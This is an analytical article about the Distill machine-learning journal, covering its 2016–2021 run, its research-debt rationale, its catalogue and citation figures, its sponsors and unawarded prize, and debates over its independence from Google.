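# The Distill journal: its founding, its sponsors, its editors' labour and its 2021 hiatus

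## What Distill was and what it published

Distill was a peer-reviewed scientific journal of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. It appeared only on the web, and its articles could include interactive diagrams. Chris Olah and Shan Carter of the Google Brain research team founded it with the backing of several AI laboratories. It published articles from September 2016 to September 2021. Its editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021 and have not resumed.

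Distill stayed small, with 32 entries listed on its front page. The founders wanted researchers to get academic credit for explaining ideas well, but in 2021 the editors publicly explained why they no longer believed a journal could achieve this. Distill also published the first "circuits" research, an attempt to work out, neuron by neuron, what neural networks (the learned programs behind most current AI) compute.

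### From an informal start to an indefinite hiatus

The first article, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016), came out on 8 September 2016. It explained four ways of extending the recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes text or sound one step at a time. Three more articles followed that year.

The journal formally launched on 20 March 2017 with two announcements, both titled *Distill*. Carter and Olah's post (2017) on Google's research blog presented the journal, prizes for outstanding explanations and tools for making interactive articles. Michael Nielsen's post (2017) for the start-up investor Y Combinator named Olah and Carter as the founding editors and pointed readers to the articles already online. Nielsen was a research fellow at Y Combinator's research arm and sat on the journal's steering committee. Two days later Olah and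 Carter published the essay *Research Debt* (2017), which made the case for the project.

Some sources date Distill's founding to 2016 and others to 2017, and both are defensible. The launch announcements support 2017, but the journal's own records start earlier. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists monthly issues numbered by calendar month, starting with volume 1, issue 9, in September 2016. In a side note to a 2018 editorial, the editors explained that Distill had run informally for several months before it launched as a journal. Their 2021 closing notice uses both counts, with "the past five years" in one place and "after four years" in another. The difference matters a little for the label "peer-reviewed", because the journal had no official review policy at the start and its earliest articles were reviewed only informally.

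On 14 August 2018 the editors reported that Distill had published twelve papers, attracted more than a million readers and averaged 23 citations per paper (Distill, 2018). They noted that this average would have put Distill in the top 2% of the journals in a standard citation index, but called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers that people cite. With twelve papers, one or two popular tutorials can also account for much of the average. The editors had received 59 submissions for the prize, some of them lecture series many hours long, and had not yet managed to pick a winner. They also rewrote the review rules after finding that they had promised authors more help than they could give.

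Distill published irregularly. It released each article as soon as its review was complete and grouped each month's articles into an issue afterwards, so the list of issues shows which months had new articles. The list has 33 issues for the 61 months from September 2016 to September 2021. Distill published nothing between May and October 2017. In 2020, its busiest year, it published in every month except July and October.

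On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus "which may be extended indefinitely". The editors were burnt out and had come to doubt that a journal was the right form for what they wanted to do. Papers already under review could still go ahead, so the two most recent articles came out after the announcement, in September 2021. Both are introductions to graph neural networks, which work on data in the form of points and the links between them. In 2026 the home page, Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, still describes the journal as "on an indefinite hiatus" and gives its years of operation as 2016 to 2021.

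Only a handful of people ran Distill. At the launch, Olah was a research scientist at Google Brain and Carter was a software engineer there. Arvind Satyanarayan, whose background was in data visualization and human-computer interaction, joined them as an editor in 2018. Olah drafted the hiatus notice with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. Cammarata and Greydanus also wrote for the journal, as did Ludwig Schubert, who co-authored six of the 32 entries, most of them about looking inside neural networks.

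### What a journal is for

In peer review, researchers who had no part in an article read it before publication, ask for changes and advise an editor on whether to accept it. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online without waiting for peer review. Most preprints in physics and machine learning go to arXiv, a free public server that checks submissions only lightly. Machine-learning researchers could therefore already reach readers without a journal when Distill opened, which raises the question of what Distill was meant to add.

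*Changes in the value chain* (Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet, 2002) lists four functions of scientific communication that have become standard among scholars of publishing: registration, certification, awareness and archiving. Registration records who found what and when. Certification vouches for quality, and includes peer review. Awareness brings the work to people who can use it, and archiving keeps it available for later readers. The paper cites a scholar named Gross, who described peer review as a negotiation over how large a claim an article may make. A larger claim gives the article higher standing but takes harder bargaining.

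Distill made arrangements for all four. For registration it used two identifiers. An ISSN is a number for a whole periodical, and a DOI is a permanent number for a single article, which leads to the article even if its web address changes. The first Distill article has a DOI ending in 00001. Distill registered its DOIs with an agency called Crossref. Crossref's *Introduction to journals and articles* explains that the agency then shares the details with library search systems, specialist databases and services that count citations. The founders wanted libraries and hiring committees to see a web page full of moving diagrams as a publication like any other.

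Distill's certification process was less ordinary, and its page for authors described three stages. First, an editor judged whether the submission was a fit, which took roughly one to four weeks. Outside reviewers then took about one to three months to assess the writing and design as well as the science. Review continued after publication. Any reader could raise a problem, and if the authors left a serious one unanswered, the journal could show it in the margin of the article. Editors and reviewers worked on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. When an article came out, its reviews and full revision history became public.

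Distill relied on its large readership and its listing in Google Scholar, which Nielsen expected to help authors get credit, to make its articles known. Archiving is a concern for a publication with no paper copies. The organisation behind the ISSN runs a monitoring service, described in ISSN's *Keepers Registry*, partly to flag electronic journals still at risk of loss. Distill kept its articles in standard web formats with copies around the world, deposited them with the Internet Archive, and allowed any library to store them without asking. It also planned to look into joining LOCKSS, a network of libraries that hold copies of one another's journals.

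MSP's *Background*, a web page by a publisher of mathematics journals, calls registration, archiving and dissemination "legacy functions" that authors can now easily get without a journal. If that is right, certification is the hardest of a journal's four functions to replace. It was also the one Distill's founders cared about most, since their complaint was that good explanations did not count as real contributions.

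### The catalogue

About half of what Distill published explains other people's work. Distill's page for authors listed reviews, tutorials, primers and perspective articles under the heading of exposition. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* is the journal's own example. It covers four techniques that other researchers had invented, and Olah and Carter added an account of the trick all four share. When a network has to select where in its memory to read, it reads from everywhere at once, to different degrees, and it can learn these degrees because they can change smoothly. Other expositions cover t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat page, and momentum, a way of speeding up the search for a good solution in training.

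Besides exposition, the journal accepted research (new results) and commentary (non-technical essays on subjects from public policy to the conduct of science). It gave *Research Debt* as its example of commentary. According to its page for authors, the journal was also open to datasets, tools and more unusual work, but no entry on the front page clearly belongs in that category.

Much of the research is about what happens inside neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from neurons in the layer before, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. As OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the network adjusts its weights during training until it masters a task, without anyone writing them by hand. The largest systems have billions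 of weights, and the result of training is a tangle that no person can easily read.

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Mechanistic interpretability does this by analysing the network's internal parts. A circuit is a small group of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. In networks that recognise images, for example, some neurons respond to curves. One of these neurons, the simpler neurons that feed it, and the weights between them make up a circuit.

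Distill lists its 32 entries with titles, authors and one-line summaries, but without dates or kinds. The years in the table below come from the lists *Distill 2016* to *Distill 2021* in ML Anthology, an online bibliography of machine-learning papers. Those lists omit the two editorials, which have their own dates. The kinds are judgements based on comparing each entry's title and summary with the definitions for authors. An entry counts under interpretability if its main subject is what goes on inside a trained network or why the network gives the answer it does.

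| Year | Exposition | Research | Commentary | Threads | Editorials | All entries | Of these, on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2018 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2019 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 9 |

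The counts by year are reliable and agree with the editors' own figure of twelve papers by August 2018 (four, five and three, without the editorial). The classification by kind is less certain. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* and *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* are listed as exposition because Distill put perspective articles there, though a reader might well call both commentary. *Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* is also listed as exposition, because Nielsen called it expository. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of derivations with code, could be research or exposition. *A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'* consists of six comments on a disputed paper with replies from the paper's authors, and is listed as commentary because no other category fits better.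 Moving all five would change no total by more than three.

The nine interpretability entries begin with *Feature Visualization* (2017) and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), and interpretability accounts for more than half of the 2020 entries. A looser definition would add two more: the handwriting article, which lets readers watch the inside of a network as it writes, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, about a tool for both visualizing networks and making art. Even with these included, Distill's scope was broader than interpretability. It also published tutorials on statistics and optimization, an argument that AI safety research needs social scientists, and a review of how interactive articles work.

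Two of the 32 entries are cover pages for threads, Distill's term for running series of short invited articles and comments on one question. Distill described the format as an experiment that it would try twice and then reconsider. *Thread: Circuits* grew to nine articles. It ran from March 2020 to April 2021, according to Transformer Circuits Thread, the website of a later project that builds on it. *Thread: Differentiable Self-organizing Systems*, about getting many simple parts to arrange themselves into a working whole, grew to four. Each of these thirteen articles is a separate publication. For example, *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata and colleagues, has its own publication date, 30 January 2021, and its own DOI, which extends the thread's DOI.

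This is why counts of Distill's output differ so much. ML Anthology has 43 items because it includes both the thread articles and the thread covers but omits the editorials. Without the covers, there are 41 articles. The counting method also changes interpretability's share of the journal, which is 9 of the 32 entries on the front page but 17 of the 41 articles. Nine of those 17 belong to the Circuits thread.

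## Research debt and the case for a journal of explanations

Distill gave so much space to explaining existing work because its founders thought machine learning was badly short of explanations. They called the problem research debt, which Olah and Carter defined in *Research Debt* as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labour is the work of getting an idea from one person to another. An author can do most of this work so that readers follow easily, or leave each reader to struggle with it. The name comes from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in software that cause trouble later.

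Olah and Carter supported the idea with simple arithmetic. If an author spends effort *a* explaining an idea and each of *N* readers spends effort *b* understanding it, the total effort is *a* + *bN*. Extra work on the explanation raises *a* once but lowers *b* for every reader. The average post on Olah's blog had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours. In a research field, everyone tries to understand everyone else, so each new member adds to the others' reading. At some point people give up and specialise, and the field splits into groups that struggle to build on each other's work.

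Olah and Carter did not measure how much research debt machine learning carried. They also did not point out that, by their formula, spending a hundred extra hours explaining a paper with a dozen readers will rarely save those readers as much time in total. Their argument therefore supports carefully explaining ideas that many people need, but gives much less reason to perfect every paper.

Research debt includes poor exposition, bad notation and ideas that nobody has properly digested. Olah and Carter suspected that some researchers had thought of much better versions of their published ideas but had not published them, because an improved version often could not be published on its own. Sam Greydanus, one of Distill's authors, blamed the pace of the field. He wrote in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) that most researchers write more than one paper a year, and that many of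 these papers are badly written, soon out of date or wrong.

### The research distiller

Olah and Carter wanted a recognised role for people who reduce research debt. They called them research distillers: researchers whose main contribution is to digest and explain ideas, including other people's. They thought one person writing a textbook would spread their energy over too many ideas to do the job. They also ruled out writers without research expertise, since refining an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it.

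Few researchers did this work, but Olah and Carter doubted that it was because they disliked explaining. In their experience, many wanted to do it but had no career path and nowhere to learn, and their colleagues did not see explanation as a real research contribution. Some people also have an incentive to make their results look difficult, though Olah and Carter thought most good researchers did not care much about that.

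Olah was partly describing himself. On the day of the launch, he announced on his blog, colah (2017), that he would stop publishing deep learning articles there and write for Distill instead. The blog's articles had been read more than two million times, and university courses around the world used some of them. Even so, he described his main contribution as "knowing how to draw in addition to understanding machine learning", and said his work often "felt illegitimate in some way". About a year earlier, he had begun to worry that explaining other people's discoveries kept him from doing his best work. He answered that worry with the idea of research debt, and found that other people shared it.

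The evidence for the problem was therefore mostly one person's experience and some conversations. Olah's case was also unusual, because he already had a huge audience and a job at Google Brain. He acknowledged that excellent distillers could get very good jobs, but he complained that outsiders couldn't see how they got hired, which made it a big gamble for a young researcher to set out to become a distiller.

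### Popular stories, reviews and polish

Explanation in this sense differs from popular science, which is written for people outside a field and can leave out whatever they would not follow. A research distiller writes for other researchers, who need to use the idea afterwards. Later writers have used the vocabulary more loosely, in ways that would also cover good popular science. *Distillation and Pedagogy*, a page on the forum LessWrong, defines distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, takes up the idea of research debt and proposes an effort to translate technical research into its most accessible forms.

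Review articles are closer to what the founders wanted, but a reviewer can do a good job by accurately reporting who found what, in the terms of the original papers. A distiller may have to replace those terms with better notation or a better picture. That is why Olah and Carter objected to thinking of explanation as polish on a finished result. In 2018 Distill's editors described the best explanations as "interfaces to ideas", ways of thinking about a concept that readers can try out. Their main example was Gabriel Goh's article on momentum.

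Momentum is a modification of gradient descent, the standard method for training a neural network. In gradient descent, a computer works out which small change to the weights would reduce the network's error fastest, makes that change and repeats. With momentum, the computer also carries over part of its previous movement. If *w* stands for the weights, *f* for the error, α for the step size and β for the share carried over, each step is:

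z ← βz + ∇f(w), then w ← w − αz

People often explain momentum in gradient descent by comparing it to a heavy ball that rolls downhill without getting stuck in small dips. In *Why Momentum Really Works*, Goh (2017) accepted this explanation but pointed out that it doesn't account for many important things momentum does.

Goh instead worked through a simple case exactly: an error surface shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. The problem splits into separate directions, each with its own curvature λ (an eigenvalue). In ordinary gradient descent, each step multiplies the error in a direction by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size. Because α is the same for every direction, a value large enough to make progress along the shallow directions can overshoot in the steep ones.

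One of Goh's diagrams has three directions, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. By his formulas, ordinary gradient descent with the best step size leaves 98%, 80% and 98% of the error in these directions after each step. With the best settings for momentum, about 82% remains per step in all three directions in the long run. At these rates, reducing the slowest error to a thousandth of its size takes about 345 steps without momentum and about 35 with it, which a reader could not predict from the heavy-ball analogy alone.

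According to the 2018 editorial, Goh found gaps in his own thinking when he turned his mental picture into a working diagram, because momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways". The editors probably meant that, over a range of settings, the error in every direction shrinks at the same long-run rate, √β per step, whatever the curvature, as the identical 82% figures illustrate. Goh called this surprising in a footnote.

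The editors had worked on the article, so they were not neutral judges of how the diagram helped its author. Goh's acknowledgments credit Carter with completely redesigning many of the interactive diagrams and Olah with detailed editing. They also thank an anonymous reviewer for pointing out two non-trivial errors, so ordinary peer review improved the article too. The example is still evidence that explanation is more than polish, because Goh had to rework the subject before he could explain it this way. Distill nevertheless classed the article as exposition, so a hiring committee that ranked exposition below research would have had no reason to make an exception for it.

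### The founding theory

A shortage of explanations is not by itself a reason to start a journal. The founders' reason was a theory about academic credit, which has three premises:

1. Valuable explanations, visualisations and tools go unmade because they do not count as publications.
2. A journal with DOIs, an ISSN and peer review makes them count.
3. Authors will then make more of them.

The launch posts contain all three ideas, though not as a list. In their 2021 closing notice, Distill's editors restated the theory but also rejected it.

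People argued about the theory from the start. The launch set off a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and Hacker Newsletter's *Issue #344* (2017) included it among the week's links. Several commenters wrote as academics, and they raised most of the practical objections. Most used pseudonyms, so their accounts of how universities work are hard to check.

### Credit or time?

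Carter and Olah argued at the launch that without a suitable venue, many significant contributions "don't count as 'real academic contributions'" and their authors cannot get academic support. Distill's home page described a common workaround, the proxy paper. A researcher who has built an interactive visualisation, for example, also writes a conventional paper about it so that there is something to cite. According to Distill, this multiplies the effort and divides attention.

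Commenters on Hacker News also thought so little of this work existed because it took too long. One, a junior faculty member in machine learning who knew no web development, admired the articles but could not imagine spending the time to make one, and planned to discourage students from trying unless they were especially good at the tools and keen to use them. Another listed what an author would have to learn, including web design and several programming libraries, and predicted that the work would fall to miserable graduate students who should be learning how to do research.

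These objections weaken the founders' theory but do not refute it, because whether an article is worth the time depends partly on how much credit it earns. If the main obstacle is the time and skill an article demands, a journal can offer full academic credit and still receive few submissions. The founders seem to have recognized this, since they launched software tools and editorial help alongside the journal. Carter and Olah had also seen many "incredible demonstrations" of interactive work in the years before Distill, so the lack of a venue had not stopped everyone.

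### What would make an article count

The founders argued for making Distill a journal because universities already knew how to recognise one, and at the launch Nielsen pointed to its identifiers and Google Scholar listing. On Hacker News, the Distill team reported about 80 conversations in three weeks, mostly with academic researchers, and an extremely positive response. They had enthusiastic supporters among the faculty at Stanford, Berkeley, Toronto and Montreal. However, professors who liked the idea of the journal would not necessarily hire someone on the strength of an article in it.

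The commenters disagreed about how hiring worked. One claimed that many computer science committees made a first cut by checking candidates' h-index on Google Scholar (a researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each). If so, a Distill article would count as soon as other people cited it. Another commenter, who sat on such committees, thought a new kind of publication needed at least one member willing to fight for it, and offered to be that member if the work was good enough. That is encouraging for Distill, but the result would depend on who is on the committee.

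One commenter's objection, the most detailed, concerned citation indexes. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive, and a new journal needs about two years to establish a meaningful one. Researchers with exciting results want a high-impact journal immediately, so they publish elsewhere, and the new journal never gets the articles it needs. The commenter also believed that European universities judged their researchers by Web of Science, a commercial database whose owner decides which journals to include, and that supervisors at public universities would not let their students publish in Distill if it was not listed there. The commenter suggested relying at first on industry researchers, who depended less on these scores.

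Distill's early authors did come mostly from industry. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, examined its first ten articles for The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018) and found that 21 of the 26 author credits belonged to Google employees. He was mainly worried about independence, but his count also matters for the theory, because people with jobs at Google could risk publishing in a journal that universities might ignore. Their articles were therefore a poor test of whether universities would recognise it.

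Anderson was also unimpressed by the ISSN, which he called a clerical step that thousands of journals and magazines complete. He was right, because a hiring committee can't judge the quality of a journal's articles from its ISSN. The theory therefore depended on peer review and on the reputation Distill could build. Downes, replying on his own website, thought people already took Distill seriously and that other scholarly publications needed to adapt. He mentioned that one of its articles had distracted him for a good fifteen minutes.

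Distill's attempt to look like a proper journal also disadvantaged authors. The editors wanted readers to see each article as a primary publication, not as an "accompanying blog post" for a paper on arXiv, so Distill refused articles that were substantially similar to work formally published elsewhere. An author could not add a Distill version to a conference paper that already counted as a publication. One Hacker News commenter had proposed a site for that kind of add-on, with the code, extra material and discussion that go with ordinary papers. This would have been much safer for authors, but the interactive version would have received no credit of its own.

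### A small pool of authors

The founders thought it would take more than credit to bring in more authors. In the Hacker News thread, one of them hoped to match designers who wanted to get into machine learning with researchers who had papers to write, and eventually to offer grants so that research groups could employ a distiller. Several designers and developers in the thread were eager to take part. Another commenter defended the effort, arguing that most of the thinking behind an explanation is already part of doing research.

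The number of articles did not grow in Distill's first two years. The editors attributed this to a small pool of potential authors and editors, and considered whether to change their standards. They decided that a small, "bespoke" journal was fine for the foreseeable future. They now wrote that its main purpose was to legitimise unusual work and show what was possible, which depended on the quality of the articles rather than their number.

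That is a reasonable aim for a journal, but more modest than getting many more researchers to write explanations. It is also much harder to test. Two years of low output are at least some evidence that authors are not coming forward, but the editors of a journal meant as an example can publish three articles a year and still claim it is working.

### The figures of August 2018

The small number of papers and a mismatch between data sources both weaken the editors' claim that an average of 23 citations per paper put Distill in the top 2% of journals. The editors compared Distill's Google Scholar citations with rankings from Journal Citation Reports, which counts citations from a narrower set of publications. Google Scholar also counts citations from preprints and theses, so its totals are usually higher.

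Distill's more than a million readers and 2.9 million views are evidence of its popularity. Olah knew that a large audience did not bring academic standing, because his blog had already passed two million reads when he wrote that his work felt illegitimate. Some Distill articles had notebooks attached, web pages where readers could rerun and change the code. Over 6,000 readers, about 3% of those who had viewed these articles, had opened the notebooks, which is a better sign of serious interest.

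Citations come closer to recognition, because researchers usually cite work they have used or want to discuss. If some committees did screen candidates by h-index, an article with 23 citations would have helped its author. But researchers can cite a blog post too, and some of Olah's posts had become standard references without being published in a journal. To show that Distill's status as a journal made a difference, the editors would have needed cases where a university hired or promoted someone partly because of a Distill article and would not have given a blog post the same credit, but they reported none in their 2018 update.

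## Sponsors, independence and neutrality

Distill's academic standing also depended on who controlled it. A university has less reason to count an article as a publication if the author's employer also runs the journal. Carter and Olah called Distill "an independent organization" when they announced it on Google's research blog, but both worked for Google, and they made the announcement in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. OpenAI and DeepMind are AI laboratories, and DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company. YC Research was Y Combinator's research arm.

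### What the backers contributed

Distill had four institutional backers at its launch, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported the accompanying prize. An organisation can back a journal with money, staff time or a respected name on a committee.

| Backer | Money | Staff time | Steering committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | None on record from the team itself | Employed both founding editors | No names in its launch post |
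| OpenAI | None on record from the organisation, but Greg Brockman gave to the prize | None on record at the launch | Andrej Karpathy |
| DeepMind | Part of the prize fund | None on record | Shakir Mohamed |
| YC Research | None on record | None on record beyond the committee | Michael Nielsen |
| Open Philanthropy | $25,000 for the prize | Administered the prize | None on record |

All the money in the table was for the Distill Prize, which was legally separate from the journal. The launch posts mention no grant to the journal itself, and any budget it had is not public. In DeepMind's announcement, Mohamed and King called their laboratory a "contributing sponsor" of the prize. In OpenAI's, Brockman and Karpathy said only that "Greg is helping fund" it. Distill's prize page lists Brockman and Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, under their own names but DeepMind as an organisation, so the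 two men probably gave their own money.

How much staff time Google contributed is hard to determine. It paid Olah's and Carter's salaries, but Distill's editors described themselves in 2018 as volunteers who edited on top of their normal research jobs. Google more clearly supported the research behind some of the articles. In March 2018 its open-source blog publicised *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in a post with the same title. The post presents the article as a continuation of Google's work on the image program DeepDream. It describes what "we" had shown the year before in "the online journal Distill", and does not call Distill a Google journal.

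Carter and Olah described the steering committee as leaders from machine learning and user interface design. It had at least six members. Besides Karpathy, Mohamed and Nielsen, *Google Distill* (2017), an article on the website of the technical publisher Packt, names Mike Bostock, who created a popular tool for drawing charts on web pages, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the New York Times. The sixth was Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher. In 2018 the editors thanked him for helping them find independent editors through the committee.

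Little is public about what else the committee did. Distill's page for authors invited people with concerns about misconduct to contact the committee's members individually, but did not say whether they could overrule or replace an editor. Without that power, the committee could advise the editors and lend the journal its members' reputations, but could do little to protect the journal from a sponsor or the editors' own interests.

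The journal's publisher was the Distill Working Group. Distill's page for archivists describes it as a group of machine learning researchers based mainly in San Francisco, but does not specify whether it was a company, a charity or an informal group. Kent Anderson, the publishing executive who counted Distill's authors in 2018, found no record of a separate legal entity and reported that Google owned the journal's web domain. Both findings would fit a Google project, but also an informal group led by two Google employees, because a group that is not a legal entity needs someone else to hold its property.

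### The Distill Prize

The prize was for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas in machine learning, and Brockman and Karpathy stressed that the work could have appeared in any venue. Distill expected each prize to be worth $10,000. The organisers planned to award prizes every year from 2018 for work done before 1 January, and to choose the winners by the end of February. The number of prizes would depend on how much outstanding work there was. People could nominate others but not themselves.

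The prize started with an endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Brockman, Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, enough for twelve prizes of the expected size. Olah announced on his blog, colah, that he would give $25,000, and Open Philanthropy gave the same amount. Brockman, Dean and DeepMind gave the remaining $75,000. Their individual amounts are not public, though equal shares of $25,000 would match the total.

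Open Philanthropy's page on its March 2017 grant, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy hoped the prize would encourage researchers to understand thoroughly how machine learning systems work, which it expected could make undesirable side effects less likely. It also wanted to meet researchers who could think and write clearly about these systems, since they might be more willing to think about the risks of advanced AI. It wrote that clear explanations might eventually make machine learning more interpretable and transparent, but that this was not a major reason for the grant.

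Open Philanthropy also estimated a 60% chance that, without its funding, someone would have administered the prize just as well, a 30% chance that the administration would have been worse, and a 10% chance that the prize would not have gone ahead. It still thought its help with the administration would be significant for Distill.

Judging for the prize then stalled. The organisers missed their February 2018 deadline, and in August the editors still had no good process for evaluating the lecture series among the 59 submissions. They also blamed their own perfectionism for the delay, and set a new target of Thanksgiving 2018.

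There is no public record of anyone receiving the prize. Distill's prize page names no winners, and the editors did not mention the prize when they closed the journal in 2021. In 2026 Distill's home page still advertised "$10,000 Prizes". There is also no public record of what happened to the endowment. Open Philanthropy's estimate covered the risk that the prize would fail without its help, but the prize had the money and administrative support and still seems never to have had a winner.

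The failure also shows that the legal separation between prize and journal meant little in practice. According to the prize page, the journal neither funded nor awarded the prize, and work published in Distill got no preference. But in the journal's editorial, the editors used "we" when reporting on the judging and apologised for the delay. The prize seems to have depended on some of the same overworked people as the journal.

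### Independence and neutrality

People used "independent" and "neutral" for two different qualities of Distill. A journal is independent if the organisations that fund it or employ its editors cannot influence what it publishes. A neutral journal belongs to none of an article's co-authors or their employers, so readers have no reason to credit the article mainly to one person or laboratory.

A journal can be independent or neutral without being both. A lecturer with no sponsors can publish whatever they like on a personal blog, but a guest who co-writes a post there will probably get less of the credit. A company's journal could be neutral but not independent if it let outside researchers share credit evenly but had its editors turn down articles that embarrassed the company.

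Olah gave neutrality as one of his reasons for leaving his blog. He thought personal blogs would always give much more credit to their owners. Company blogs had a similar problem, because they excluded outside collaborators and often played down individual contributors. Distill listed the authors and their affiliations at the top of each article, as a traditional paper does, and otherwise tried to avoid drawing attention to itself.

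This mattered for most of what Distill published, since 26 of the 30 non-editorial entries on its front page have more than one author. The clearest case is the 2019 discussion of a disputed paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer). Twelve people signed it, including the paper's authors and the researchers who commented on it. If one side had published the exchange on its own website, it would have controlled how the other side's words appeared.

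Distill was less neutral when one of its editors was an author. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has seven authors, and the page presents them all in the same way, but two of them founded the journal in which the other five were publishing. Outsiders may doubt that the journal judged such an article fairly, and may also give the editors too much of the credit.

### Was Distill a Google house journal?

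In 2018 Anderson wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that Distill looked like a house journal, one that a company publishes mainly for its own researchers. He had documented some good reasons to think so: Google Brain employed all three editors, Google staff had most of the author credits in the first ten articles, and Google owned the domain. He emailed the editors and a member of the steering committee to ask why the journal existed, but nobody replied.

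Anderson also wrote that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors, which he called incestuous. That cannot be right as a count of people, because Distill had only three editors at the time. He reached 12 by adding up six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Satyanarayan, so he was counting author credits and including the same person several times. The author lists on Distill's front page give these figures for the first ten articles:

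| What is counted | Total | Involving an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Author credits | 28 | 12 |
| Different people | 15 | 3 |
| Articles | 10 | 7 |

Anderson's total of 26 credits is two short, which makes little difference. Counting people instead of credits lowers the editors' share from nearly half to one in five, or three of the fifteen authors. Those three include Satyanarayan, who, as Anderson noted, became an editor two months after his article came out. If he is not counted as an editor, the share falls to two of fifteen.

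However, the number of articles supports Anderson's concern better than his own figure did, since Olah or Carter, both founding editors, had signed seven of the first ten. His count of Google staff, like his count of editors, includes the same people more than once, and Olah and Carter account for 11 of the 21 Google credits. The five outside credits probably belong to five different people, in which case about two-thirds of the fifteen authors worked at Google, still a high proportion for a journal that called itself independent.

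One of Anderson's readers pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also published house journals. Anderson agreed, but replied that those journals carried the company's name, so readers knew who published them. This was a narrower and stronger complaint. A journal full of Google research does no harm if it is labelled as such, but Distill's founders had told readers that it was independent without explaining who owned or controlled it.

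Another reader had been trying to help an author with a plagiarism claim against a different technology company's house journal. That journal had no ISSN, contact details or publication dates, and had apparently ceased to exist. Nobody at the company wanted to help. Distill, by contrast, had an ISSN, DOIs and an email address for ethics complaints, and it promised to consult the research community when problems arose. But a complainant would still not have known which organisation was legally responsible.

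Anderson speculated that Google was keeping quiet about its ownership of Distill because a company that openly published a journal would count as a media company rather than a platform, and would face a publisher's liabilities and oversight. He offered no evidence specific to Distill. He argued that Google, Facebook and Twitter generally tried to avoid being labelled media companies, and that this "might explain" why Google made no claim to the journal.

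There are good reasons to doubt this. Google let its employees launch Distill on its research blog under their own names and job titles, and later promoted their articles, so it did not hide the connection. It already published its own research on blogs under its own name, and a small, openly branded machine learning journal seems unlikely to have created extra legal risk. A simpler explanation is that Distill was a side project of two Google employees, who got their employer's approval and asked people they knew at other laboratories for support. This would also explain why Distill had no legal entity.

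The simpler explanation doesn't prove that Distill was independent. An employer can influence its staff without instructing them, for example through their sense of which projects will help their careers. Anderson reported no case in which Google had interfered with an editorial decision, but he was an outsider, and the editors did not answer his questions. He advised Distill to separate itself from the company where its editors worked, and to add an editorial board and a layer of management. Olah later moved to OpenAI and Satyanarayan to MIT, so Google no longer employed all the editors, though OpenAI had been one of the journal's original backers.

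### Acting editors

Distill's main safeguard was the acting editor. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, editors could not take part in reviewing an article if they were among its authors or could not be objective about it. Instead, they had to choose an acting editor from the relevant research community, at arm's length from the authors, and the review log recorded who it was.

The editors had been using acting editors before they wrote these procedures down. At first they found acting editors through the steering committee, but conflicts were so common that they wanted a way to find them without going to the committee each time. They announced the new procedures in August 2018, soon after Anderson's article, but probably not in response to it. He had noticed that they were already revising their approach to peer review and had posted a form online for comments.

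The policy dealt with the most obvious problem, which is an editor accepting their own article. It had two gaps:

- The editors chose the acting editor themselves. Someone at arm's length from the authors might still hesitate to reject an article by the people who had invited them, especially in a field where everyone might meet again as reviewers or employers. A steering committee with the power to make the appointment would have been a better safeguard.
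- It had no specific rule about employers. The editors expected to know many of the authors and required everyone to disclose such relationships during the review. But a Google editor could still handle an article by a Google colleague, as long as the editor felt able to be objective. This was the conflict that Anderson's figures on Google staff were about, and the policy left it to the editor's own judgement.

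Distill published the reviews of accepted articles, so outsiders could check how an acting editor had handled a particular one. But they could not tell whether editors' own submissions were accepted more easily than other authors', because that would require comparing acceptance rates, and reviews of unpublished articles stayed private unless their authors chose to share them.

### Editor articles over the whole run

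The share of articles by editors fell after the first ten. Olah or Carter signed 7 of the first ten entries and 6 of the next 20, or 43% of the 30 entries that are not editorials. A broader definition of editor would barely change the total. Both founders also signed Satyanarayan's only entry, and counting Cammarata, Greydanus and Tam, who helped draft the closing notice, adds one entry, the cover page of the thread on self-organizing systems.

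The share of articles by editors depends more on how the threads are counted. The Circuits thread as a whole lists both Olah and Carter as authors. If at least one of them co-wrote each of its nine articles, editors wrote or co-wrote 21 of the 41 articles in the count that includes thread articles, or about half.

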